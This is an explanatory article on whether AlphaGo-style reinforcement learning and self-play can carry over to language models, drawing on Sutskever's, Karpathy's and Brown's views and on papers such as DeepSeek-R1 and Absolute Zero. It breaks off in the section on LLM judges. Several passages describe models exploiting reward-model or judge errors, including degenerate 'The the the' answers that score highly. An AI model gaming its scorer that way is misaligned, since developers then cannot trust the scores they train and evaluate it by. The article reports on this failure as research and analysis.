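# What Ilya Sutskever, Andrej Karpathy and Noam Brown have said about AlphaGo-style self-play for language models

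## What did AlphaGo do, and why is it compared with language models?

AlphaGo is a computer program from Google DeepMind that plays the board game Go. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none, the first win by a program over a professional on the full-sized board. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its successors became stronger than AlphaGo without studying any human games. They used reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error that makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. They also used self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

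A large language model (LLM), like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that learns to predict text and is then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Most of what it learns comes from human writing. AlphaGo also started by copying people but became much better than them at Go, which is why researchers keep comparing LLMs with it. Sequoia Capital called combining LLMs with AlphaGo-style learning a "holy grail" for leading labs in the introduction to *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, its podcast about OpenAI's model o1. It described o1, a 2024 model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, as the most general merging of the two so far. Sequoia invests in AI companies, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm somewhat.

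### The three researchers

Ilya Sutskever co-authored the 2016 AlphaGo paper and was OpenAI's chief scientist. NVIDIA (2026) credits him with leading the research behind o1. He cofounded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and now runs it. The company still had no product or revenue in July 2026, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later Tesla's director of AI. In May 2026 he joined the rival lab Anthropic to start a team that uses the lab's model, Claude, to speed up pretraining research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of an LLM's training.

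Noam Brown researched poker programs before joining OpenAI and shares the credit for o1, as the hosts of Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* noted. He was still a research scientist at OpenAI in June 2026, when he appeared on No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*.

### AlphaGo, step by step

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with about 35 moves and 80 turns in chess. No computer can follow every line of play to the end, so a strong program has to ignore most moves and judge positions without playing them out. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks to do both and combined them in a search.

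The team first trained a policy network to imitate human players. The network gives every legal move a probability, and it learned to favour the moves people had played in 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions it had never seen, it picked the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best result from any other group.

Reinforcement learning through self-play came next. A copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself, which the program drew at random so that the network would not learn to beat only its latest self. No move earned anything until the game was over. The result z was then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the weights ρ (the adjustable numbers inside the network) changed according to this rule:

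change in ρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

Here p(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to the move a it played in position s. Dropping z and replacing a with the human's move gives the rule from the imitation stage. With z, the network becomes more likely to repeat every move from a game it won and less likely to repeat every move from a game it lost, whether the move was good or bad. It takes many games to separate the good moves from the bad. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the one that had only imitated people.

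The team then trained a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well the task is likely to end. AlphaGo's value function was a separate network that predicted the winner from a single position. When trained on human games, it memorised results, because successive positions differ by a single stone and share one result. Its error on unseen games was about twice its error on the training games (0.37 against 0.19). The team then had the network trained by reinforcement learning play itself 30 million times and used one position from each game to train the value network, and the gap almost disappeared.

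All of this happened before a match. During a match, AlphaGo also ran a tree search before each move, exploring thousands of possible continuations. At every branching point, the search followed the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average evaluation of the continuations already explored through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of visits so far, so a plausible move with few visits gets a large bonus, which shrinks as the visits add up. At each new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game by a faster and cruder network. It then used that average to update Q for every move on the path. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the most visited move.

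The imitation network gave this search better probabilities P than the reinforcement-learned network, even though the latter was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans consider several promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on a single best one. The value function, however, worked better when it came from the reinforcement-learned player.

### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero removed and kept

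Learning from human examples can limit how well a system performs. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave this as a reason to avoid them in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Their 2017 program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play instead. They also dropped the quick playouts and the hand-designed descriptions of the board, and merged the policy and value networks into one. DeepMind (2017) said the program now learned from the strongest player in the world, "AlphaGo itself".

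AlphaGo Zero kept the tree search, the value function and self-play. It also kept two things that are easy to overlook because Go supplies them. It had the exact rules, so it could work out with certainty which position would follow from any sequence of moves, and it had a perfect score for every finished game. The scoring that people use is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory, so the team trained with a variant, Tromp-Taylor scoring, that gives a definite result for any final position.

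The training ran as a loop:

1. The network looks at a position s and outputs a probability for each move, written p, and a predicted result, v. At the start its weights are random and both outputs are worthless.
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulated continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and turns the number of visits to each move into a new set of probabilities, π. These usually favour much stronger moves than p does, and the program picks its move from them.
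3. The game ends, and the rules give the result z.
4. The network's weights change so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games. The search gets stronger as a result, and the network has a better teacher than before.

As a safeguard, a new version of the network took over the production of games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game test against the best version so far. Step 4 minimises one quantity, the loss:

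l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

- z is the actual result for the player whose turn it was, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
- v is the result that the network predicted from that position.
- πₐ is the probability that the search gave to move a, and pₐ is the probability that the network alone gave to it. The sign Σₐ adds up the terms for all moves.
- θ stands for all the network's weights, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares.
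- c is a small constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. It keeps the weights from growing large, which helps to prevent memorisation.

For example, suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search visits them 400, 1,100 and 100 times. Then π is about 0.25, 0.69 and 0.06, so the network's probability for the second move was too low compared with the search result. The middle term of the loss is about 1.10, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.78 if the network's probabilities matched π exactly. If the network also predicted v = 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term adds 0.64, and training raises the prediction for such positions. Both training targets, the search's visit counts and the game's result, are produced without human judgement.

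After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves but worse at playing Go, and the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) kept the loss function and let z be 0 for a draw. They removed the tricks that relied on the Go board's symmetry and replaced the 55% test with a single network that kept updating. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, though with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating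 the games. It then lost none of 100 match games against Stockfish. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a game program can be both general and strong. The algorithm was general, but the team trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network could not play Go, whereas one LLM handles law, cookery and Python with the same weights.

### How an LLM learns today

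Leading labs no longer publish their full recipes, and they mix and repeat the later stages, but the usual order is well known.

A language model is first pretrained on a very large amount of mostly human-written text. It learns to predict each token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Mathematically, this is the same as AlphaGo's imitation stage, because both raise the log-probability of what a human did next, whether that was a token or a move.

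The model then learns to imitate good assistant responses by training, with the same objective, on examples written by people or other models. This teaches it to answer a question, whereas a purely pretrained model might continue with more questions.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People mark which of two answers they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The LLM then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores are estimates of human preferences, and an LLM can learn to exploit their errors.

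In RL with checkable rewards, the model makes many complete attempts at a mathematics problem or coding task, and a program scores each one by comparing the final answer with the known answer or running the code against tests. The simplest form of the update uses AlphaGo's 2016 rule but replaces the game result, z, with the attempt's score, usually measured against the average of other attempts at the same problem. This training stage contributed most to producing reasoning models such as o1, which write out long working before they answer.

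| | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | LLM today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of humans | 30 million Go positions | None | Pretraining, then imitation of good answers |
| Learned model of human preference | None | None | Reward model in RLHF |
| RL from a true score | Win or loss | Win or loss | Only where a checker exists |
| Source of the challenge | Earlier versions of itself | Its best version so far | Mostly collections of problems |
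| Value function | Separate network, guides the search | Part of the one network, guides the search | Sometimes used in training, seldom in answering |
| Search before acting | Tree search | Tree search | Long written reasoning, sometimes several attempts |
| Network learns to copy its own search | No | Yes | No standard counterpart |

The last row describes the central part of AlphaGo Zero, and the usual LLM recipe has only a rough equivalent. A lab can sample many attempts, keep the ones that pass a check and train the model to imitate them, which amounts to a very crude search. The usual recipe also lacks an opponent that improves with the model. Problems in a collection don't get harder as the model improves, so people or programs have to keep finding new ones. RLHF, in turn, has no counterpart in Go, because the rules determine who won and no network has to estimate it.

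### Three ingredients that can occur apart

People often conflate three things when they talk about "AlphaGo-style" training. AlphaGo Zero had all three, but each can exist without the others.

In reinforcement learning (RL) from a true score, a rule or a program determines whether an attempt succeeded. This doesn't require an opponent. For example, other programs learned to beat people at Atari video games from the game's score. LLMs already use this kind of RL in mathematics and coding.

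Search at answer time is one way to use test-time compute, the computation used to choose a move or answer a question after training has finished. Search does not depend on learning. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat searched about 70 million positions a second and judged them with hand-designed features. The nearest equivalent in LLMs is longer reasoning, which Brown (2026) presents in his Stanford lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, as a new dimension for scaling alongside training.

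In self-play, a model trains against copies of itself or on tasks those copies create. AlphaGo's policy network improved this way in 2016, without using search during those games. The most discussed form for LLMs has a proposer, which sets problems, and a solver, which tries to solve them. Self-play provides unlimited practice but needs a separate way to judge each game. In Go, the rules determine the winner. Silver and colleagues describe their method as "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss and both can see the whole board. No such rules determine the winner when two copies of an LLM argue about tax policy.

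## Why did Sutskever call data a fossil fuel, and can self-play replace it?

Sutskever was interested in self-play long before he warned that training data would run out. At OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, he saw it as a way to use increasingly cheap computing power to produce data, which was hard to get.

### Simulated wrestlers

Sutskever and four colleagues tested self-play on physical skills in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017). They built four contests in a physics simulator: a race to opposite goals, a game of blocking a runner, sumo wrestling and a penalty shoot-out. The players were a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid with 17 powered joints. In general, a win added 1,000 points and a loss subtracted 1,000. Random movements almost never win a wrestling match, so the team also rewarded basics such as standing and walking, then phased out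 these rewards early in training, leaving only the reward for the contest itself. The humanoids still learned to duck past a blocker and to feint before a shot, though neither was directly rewarded.

The group argued that a simple environment can produce complex behaviour if the difficulty comes from the opponent. An opponent of equal skill also provides the right level of challenge at every stage.

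The choice of opponent mattered a lot. Humanoid wrestlers that always trained against the latest version of their opponent won 25% of their games against wrestlers trained in other ways. Those that trained against a random version from the second half of the opponent's history won 63%. After very long training, agents also became good at beating one opponent and did worse against unfamiliar ones.

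To test whether the skills carried over, the team put a sumo-trained agent alone in the ring and pushed it with simulated wind. In the weakest wind, it stayed up for an average of 372 out of 500 steps, compared with 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. The skills did transfer, but to a similar task, since the sumo agent had been shoved throughout its training.

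Sutskever presented this work at MIT on 1 February 2018, according to the lecture summary *Meta Learning and Self Play*. He speculated that a rich enough contest could produce a society of agents with language, negotiation, trade and politics. He suggested that human brains grew because standing in the tribe came to matter more for survival than lions and tigers did. He also said that getting agents that learn through self-play to do tasks people want done was a large open problem.

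At the ScaledML conference, also in 2018, Sutskever described self-play as "a way of converting compute into data" and asked whether it could lead to artificial general intelligence, according to Hart (2018), *Ilya Sutskever's Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018*. He admitted that nobody had yet fine-tuned an agent trained by self-play to do a useful task that couldn't be done otherwise.

Answering questions after the MIT lecture, Sutskever also predicted that simply training bigger, deeper language models would go surprisingly far. OpenAI took that route, which depended on human text.

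### "We have but one internet"

In December 2024 Sutskever gave a ten-year retrospective at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The blog post *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?* reproduces much of the transcript. He argued that better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters keep increasing available compute, but data does not grow in the same way because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI, something created once that labs now use up, and said that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end".

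The comparison with fuel is imperfect because training on a page does not destroy it. A lab can reuse the page or extract cleaner text from it, but text the model has not seen still runs out, and each repetition teaches the model less.

He then listed the successors other people were proposing: agents, synthetic data (training text that models write) and inference-time compute, for which his example was o1. Self-play was not on the list. It could count as synthetic data, since it also uses compute to make training material, but Sutskever did not make that connection. He said only that working out what synthetic data should mean was a big challenge.

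The same post quotes Shital Shah on why the challenge is big. Shah argues that a model prompted to write new text mostly produces variations on what it has already read, which add little information. He suggests spending much more compute on each piece of text, for example by having the model reason at length, and then training on the result. AlphaGo Zero similarly trained its network on the results of its own search, but most writing has no equivalent of Go's rules for testing the result.

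### Did pretraining end?

Two years later, OpenAI published figures relevant to the forecast. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. He had worked with Sutskever on the wrestling paper.

The measure, also called log-perplexity, is an average over the N tokens of a test text:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

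Here p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, xᵢ, given all the earlier ones, and a lower L is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the score depends on the probability it assigned to "chocolate".

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put the loss (L) at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability each model gave the correct token (e⁻ᴸ) was about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

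Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time.

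So pretraining had not ended by late 2026, and at OpenAI it was improving faster than before. Sutskever's warning fits earlier years better. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models.

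However, neither the flat stretch nor the steep one is much evidence about a shortage of data. Loss can fall because a lab uses a larger model, a better algorithm, more text, better-chosen text or synthetic text, and OpenAI's curve does not separate these causes. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training compute, which would at least show how much of the gain came from using more compute. The test text is also OpenAI's own code, so a larger share of code in the training mix could lower the loss without any new supply of ordinary writing. The measurements are also in doubt because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it concedes that the test set is small.

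In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation for both stretches. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used its idle compute. gw presents this as the default explanation, not an established fact. If gw is right, a shortage of data was not what held OpenAI back before 2026.

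Patel and Han (2026) provide better evidence about data from a small experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with every combination of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text collections cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, while newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Much of the gain from newer collections came from broader collection and better filtering of the same internet, so "one internet" held more usable training material than labs were extracting in 2019. Patel and Han caution that filtering may help large models less. They did not test whether synthetic data can replace new text, and they expect the main driver of pretraining progress to stall if it can't.

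Sutskever's premise therefore still stands, since no one has found another source of human-written text as large as the internet. His conclusion that pretraining "as we know it" will end has not come true so far, but the quoted words make it hard to refute. Labs already use synthetic data widely, and someone could reasonably say that training on a large amount of machine-written text is a different kind of pretraining.

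Sutskever's expectation that progress would also come from sources other than pretraining has better support. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Kaplan points out more generally that pretraining loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds.

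### Sutskever's verdict in 2025

In the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever why nobody had publicly shown self-play working with LLMs. Sutskever began by explaining why self-play had interested him. He said it could create models with compute alone, which is very attractive to anyone who thinks data is the ultimate bottleneck.

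He then said that traditional self-play, in which agents compete against each other, was "too narrow". In his view, it develops skills in negotiation, conflict and strategy, along with some social skills, and is useful if those are the skills you want.

In 2018 he had hoped that these same skills would lead to general intelligence. He did not explain the change, but the arrival of LLMs is a likely reason. A 2018 agent started with no knowledge, so a society of such agents would have had to invent language. An LLM learns language and broad knowledge of the world from human text, so a bargaining contest would add only a little.

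Sutskever also thought that self-play "did find a home" in related forms. He mentioned debate, in which models argue against each other; prover–verifier training, in which one model produces a solution and another checks it; and LLM judges that have an incentive to find mistakes. These setups keep the opponent but usually lack a result as certain as the outcome of a Go game, so the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's errors, as it can with a reward model.

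Finally, he suggested that competition could make models more varied. He said LLMs from different companies resemble each other because they pretrain on the same data. If several agents work on a problem and can see what the others are trying, each has a reason to try something else.

This is plausible for research, where a second team gains little by repeating the first team's approach. But his own 2017 experiment gives it little support. In that experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained a pool of three agents from different random starting points to get varied opponents. This made the humanoid wrestlers more robust but hardly helped the ants, perhaps because the ants learned similar behaviour each time. The contests rewarded only winning, so an agent gained nothing from originality unless it helped win matches. Sutskever's version would need a reward that depends on what the other agents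 have already tried.

### Models that set their own problems

Sutskever was talking about competing agents when he complained that self-play teaches narrow skills. In proposer–solver self-play, the game can be any task a computer can check, so the range of skills could be much wider.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one LLM act as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The solver then sees part of this and has to work out the rest, which may be the output, an input that gives a certain output, or a program that fits several examples. The computer checks every answer, so no person has to write a problem or a solution. The team started with a single program that returns its input.

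The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

- r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1
- r = 1 − s otherwise

If the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, the proposer gets a reward of 0.875. The reward falls to 0.5 for four successes and 0.125 for seven, and it is zero for no successes or eight. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for problems that the solver can barely manage, whether or not they are worth solving, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

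The team tested the trained models on outside benchmarks. The overall score is the average of a coding score and a mathematics score:

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The self-taught model with 7 billion weights scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Its lead came from coding. In mathematics it scored 39.1, while models trained on human-selected mathematics problems scored as high as 45.8.

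The skills did spread beyond the training tasks. The 7B model practised only on code, yet its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, while models trained on human-selected coding problems gained an average of 0.65. This suggests that self-play does not have to be narrow, but the model may not have learned much new mathematics. The method raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B model's mathematics score from 27.5 to 38.4, but the ordinary instruction-trained version already scored 37.0. Much of the gain could come from learning to use knowledge the model already had from pretraining.

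The Llama result supports the same conclusion. Llama was a much weaker starting model, and the same method improved it by only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 points from training on human-selected problems. "Zero data" in the paper's title means no outside problems. Every model here had already been pretrained on human text, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which began with random weights.

Gains on tests that resembled the training tasks also levelled off for the smallest model (3B), while the 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 training steps. That is encouraging for larger models, but 200 steps are far too few to show that improvement would continue as it did in Go. The Llama model also occasionally produced worrying chains of reasoning, which the team called an "uh-oh moment".

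Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the program that checks answers. They made two copies of an LLM, one to set mathematics problems and one to solve them, and treated the solver's most common answer as correct. If s is the share of attempts that agree with that answer, the main part of the proposer's reward is:

r = 1 − 2|s − ½|

This value is highest, at 1, when half of the solver's attempts give the same answer, and falls to 0.25 when seven of eight do. A 4B Qwen3 model gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning. As the problems got harder, however, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, so the solver was training on a growing share of its own wrong answers.

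The most direct test of Sutskever's complaint is *SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 4B Qwen3 model against itself on simple zero-sum games. Training on Kuhn poker alone, a game with a three-card deck, improved the model's results by 8.6% in mathematics and 8.4% in general reasoning. The self-play model did better than one trained to imitate 25,000 expert games. *SPIRAL* attributes the gains to habits that poker and mathematics share, such as working through cases and calculating expected values.

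Training on a three-card game can therefore improve more than a model's bargaining and bluffing, so Sutskever's verdict was too harsh in this respect. But the model already knew mathematics from human text, and it seems to have learned from poker to apply that knowledge more carefully. These experiments reduce the need for people to write practice problems, which is useful but a smaller gain than replacing the original supply of data, which none of them does.

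### What Safe Superintelligence has said

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has revealed little about its method. In the November 2025 interview he said SSI had "a different technical approach" and was investigating ideas about generalisation, meaning how well a model applies what it has learned to new situations. He says current models generalise much worse than people, and he considers this their most fundamental weakness. He also expected SSI's system to keep learning after its release.

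Sutskever claimed good progress over the previous year but gave no results, and when self-play came up, he did not connect it with SSI's work. Nvidia's 2026 investment will give SSI about ten times as much compute, but we can't tell from the investment how SSI will use it. Any claim that SSI is building an AlphaGo for language is therefore a guess.

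## Why does Karpathy say that language models are not trained the way AlphaGo was?

Sutskever is mainly concerned with where training data will come from, while Karpathy has written more about the score that a model learns from. AlphaGo's score came from the rules of Go, but in 2024 most chatbots still got theirs from a network that imitates human preferences. Karpathy explained why this difference matters in his August 2024 post *RLHF is just barely RL*.

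### AlphaGo trained on human opinions

RLHF is formally reinforcement learning, since its update rule is much the same as AlphaGo's, but Karpathy objects to the score that goes into the rule. He imagines training AlphaGo with RLHF. People would look at pairs of board positions and pick the one they liked better. A reward model would learn to predict their choices from about 100,000 of these comparisons, and AlphaGo would then learn to play moves that lead to positions the model scores highly.

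A reward model usually learns from comparisons through this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

R(A) and R(B) are the scores the model gives to the two options. If they are 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices as well as possible, and the formula contains no information about who won the game.

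Karpathy predicts two failures. First, the score would be a misleading proxy, because the positions people like are not always winning ones. For example, a human had an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move helped AlphaGo win, but people comparing positions might well have marked it down.

He considers the second failure much worse. A reward model learns from ordinary positions, so its scores for very strange ones are unreliable, and some will be extremely high by chance. Reinforcement learning favors whatever scores highly, so it will lead to those positions. In the same way, an LLM can start answering many questions with something like "The the the the the the" because the reward model rates it highly. A lab can add such answers to the reward model's training data with low scores, but the LLM will then find other flaws.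 Karpathy says labs therefore have to stop RLHF after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

AlphaGo's value function largely avoided this problem because it learned from actual game results. If AlphaGo Zero overrated a position, it would lose games from there, and the losses would correct the estimate. A reward model gets no such correction unless people label more answers.

### Why RLHF still helps

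Karpathy still considers RLHF useful, mainly because choosing a good answer is easier than writing one. Someone who would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips can often pick the best of several. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives a similar example about backflips. People can easily say which of two backflips is better, but would find it hard to write an exact formula for a good one.

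Karpathy adds that a strong reward model can penalise made-up facts. Nathan Lambert, interviewed by Fridman in *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, said that training on preferences also improves results on mathematics and coding tests.

This advantage probably has a limit, though. People can recognise answers that are somewhat better than they could write themselves, but they can't reliably rank answers whose merits they don't understand. RLHF could therefore make a model slightly better than the people who label its answers, but it is unlikely to produce anything like AlphaGo's lead over human players.

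At the end of the post, Karpathy wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown "actual RL" on an LLM at scale in an open domain. He asked how anyone could objectively score a joke, a summary of an article or a Java program rewritten in Python. He thought the problem was solvable in principle and that whoever solved it would have a real chance of building an LLM that beats people at open-ended problem solving.

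### What DeepSeek-R1 changed

Part of this claim was soon out of date. OpenAI released o1 the following month, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe for a similar model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two models, R1 and an experimental variant called R1-Zero. R1-Zero is closer to AlphaGo Zero because it skipped the stage of imitating good answers. Its training worked like this:

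1. The team started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.
2. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions.
3. A program rewarded correct final answers, and also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required markers.
4. The training compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question and made the better ones more likely.

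The comparison in step 4 uses group-normalised scoring:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that question. Aᵢ is the attempt's weight in the update, like z in AlphaGo's 2016 rule.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the team took the most common answer from several attempts. The model also learned to reason at greater length and to check its work, although nobody had given it examples to copy at this stage. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. The run cost about $202,000 in computing at rental prices, not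 counting pretraining.

Guo and colleagues avoided reward models for reasoning tasks, for much the same reason that Karpathy had given. They did use reward models to make R1 more helpful and harmless, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning. They measured the second failure Karpathy described in a run where the helpfulness score kept rising while the language model got worse at competitive programming.

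DeepSeek had therefore shown real reinforcement learning on an LLM at scale, but not in an open domain. The reasoning questions covered mathematics, coding, science and logic, and all had answers that could be checked automatically. The team left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check. R1-Zero sometimes mixed Chinese and English, and it scored 46.6 on an instruction-following test, compared with 86.1 for DeepSeek's conventionally trained V3. Guo and colleagues say that scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable score "remains an open challenge".

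R1-Zero also depended much more on human work than AlphaGo Zero did. Its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models. The team first tried the method on smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, but their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully.

Karpathy was enthusiastic about the result. In a post that Fridman read aloud, he divided learning into two kinds, imitation and trial-and-error, and called AlphaGo his favourite simple example of both. He credited trial-and-error with almost every shocking result in deep learning. He also argued that a model could never learn R1's problem-solving strategies by imitation, because human labellers would not know which strategies suit a model.

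That seems right for imitation of people, but models can learn the strategies by copying another model. Although trial and error may be necessary to discover a strategy, copying can be a better way for other models to learn it. Guo and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on R1's answers, and it scored 72.6% on the AIME. A Qwen model of the same size that went through large-scale reinforcement learning instead scored 47.0%.

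### "Sucking supervision through a straw"

By August 2025 Karpathy was "bearish on reinforcement learning" and called reward functions "super sus", according to The Decoder. In October he told Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that reinforcement learning is "terrible" but that everything before it was much worse. This is compatible with his praise for R1, because he thinks reinforcement learning beats imitation but makes very poor use of each attempt.

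Karpathy gives the example of a model that makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem and reaches the right answer in three. Training then reinforces every token in those three attempts, including any wrong turns the model took. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt produces only a single number, which training applies to the whole attempt.

If 3% of attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.03 and the standard deviation is √(0.03 × 0.97), or about 0.171. DeepSeek's formula then gives each successful attempt a weight of 0.97 / 0.171, about +5.7, and each failed one a weight of −0.03 / 0.171, about −0.18. One success counts as much as about 32 failures.

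The result of an attempt also carries little information. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the average information in one result, in bits, is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.03, this is about 0.19 bits. The same calculations for other success rates give:

| Share of attempts that succeed | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
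| 3% | +5.7 | −0.18 | 0.19 |
| 25% | +1.7 | −0.58 | 0.81 |
| 50% | +1.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| 90% | +0.33 | −3.0 | 0.47 |

R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem on a set of competition problems from 2024. At that length and a 3% success rate, the model would get one bit of feedback for about every 45,000 tokens it writes. In pretraining, every token provides feedback. The loss of 0.76 that OpenAI published is equivalent to about 1.1 bits per token, although some of that is randomness that no model could learn to predict.

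Training does not always reinforce wrong turns overall, because they also appear in failed attempts. Suppose a third of all attempts contain a detour that has no effect on success. About 32 of the 97 failures would contain it, for a total weight of −5.6. If one of the three successes also contains it, the total is close to zero. If two do, the total is about +5.7, and training encourages the detour purely by luck. Such errors tend to even out over many problems, which is why the method works at all, but evening them out takes a lot of computation. With DeepSeek's 16 attempts per question, a 3% success rate would also leave 61% of groups with no success, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

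The 2016 version of AlphaGo had the same weakness, but AlphaGo Zero largely avoided it by learning from its own search at every move. So Karpathy's objection applies less to AlphaGo Zero's method than to the reinforcement learning that LLMs use.

Karpathy thinks people learn differently. After solving a problem, they review which parts of their work went well and which did not. He wants LLMs to do something similar and expects this to take several new ideas.

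### The judge that gave full marks to nonsense

One remedy is to score each step of an attempt. Karpathy says that labs are trying this with LLM judges, but that the judges have the same flaw as reward models.

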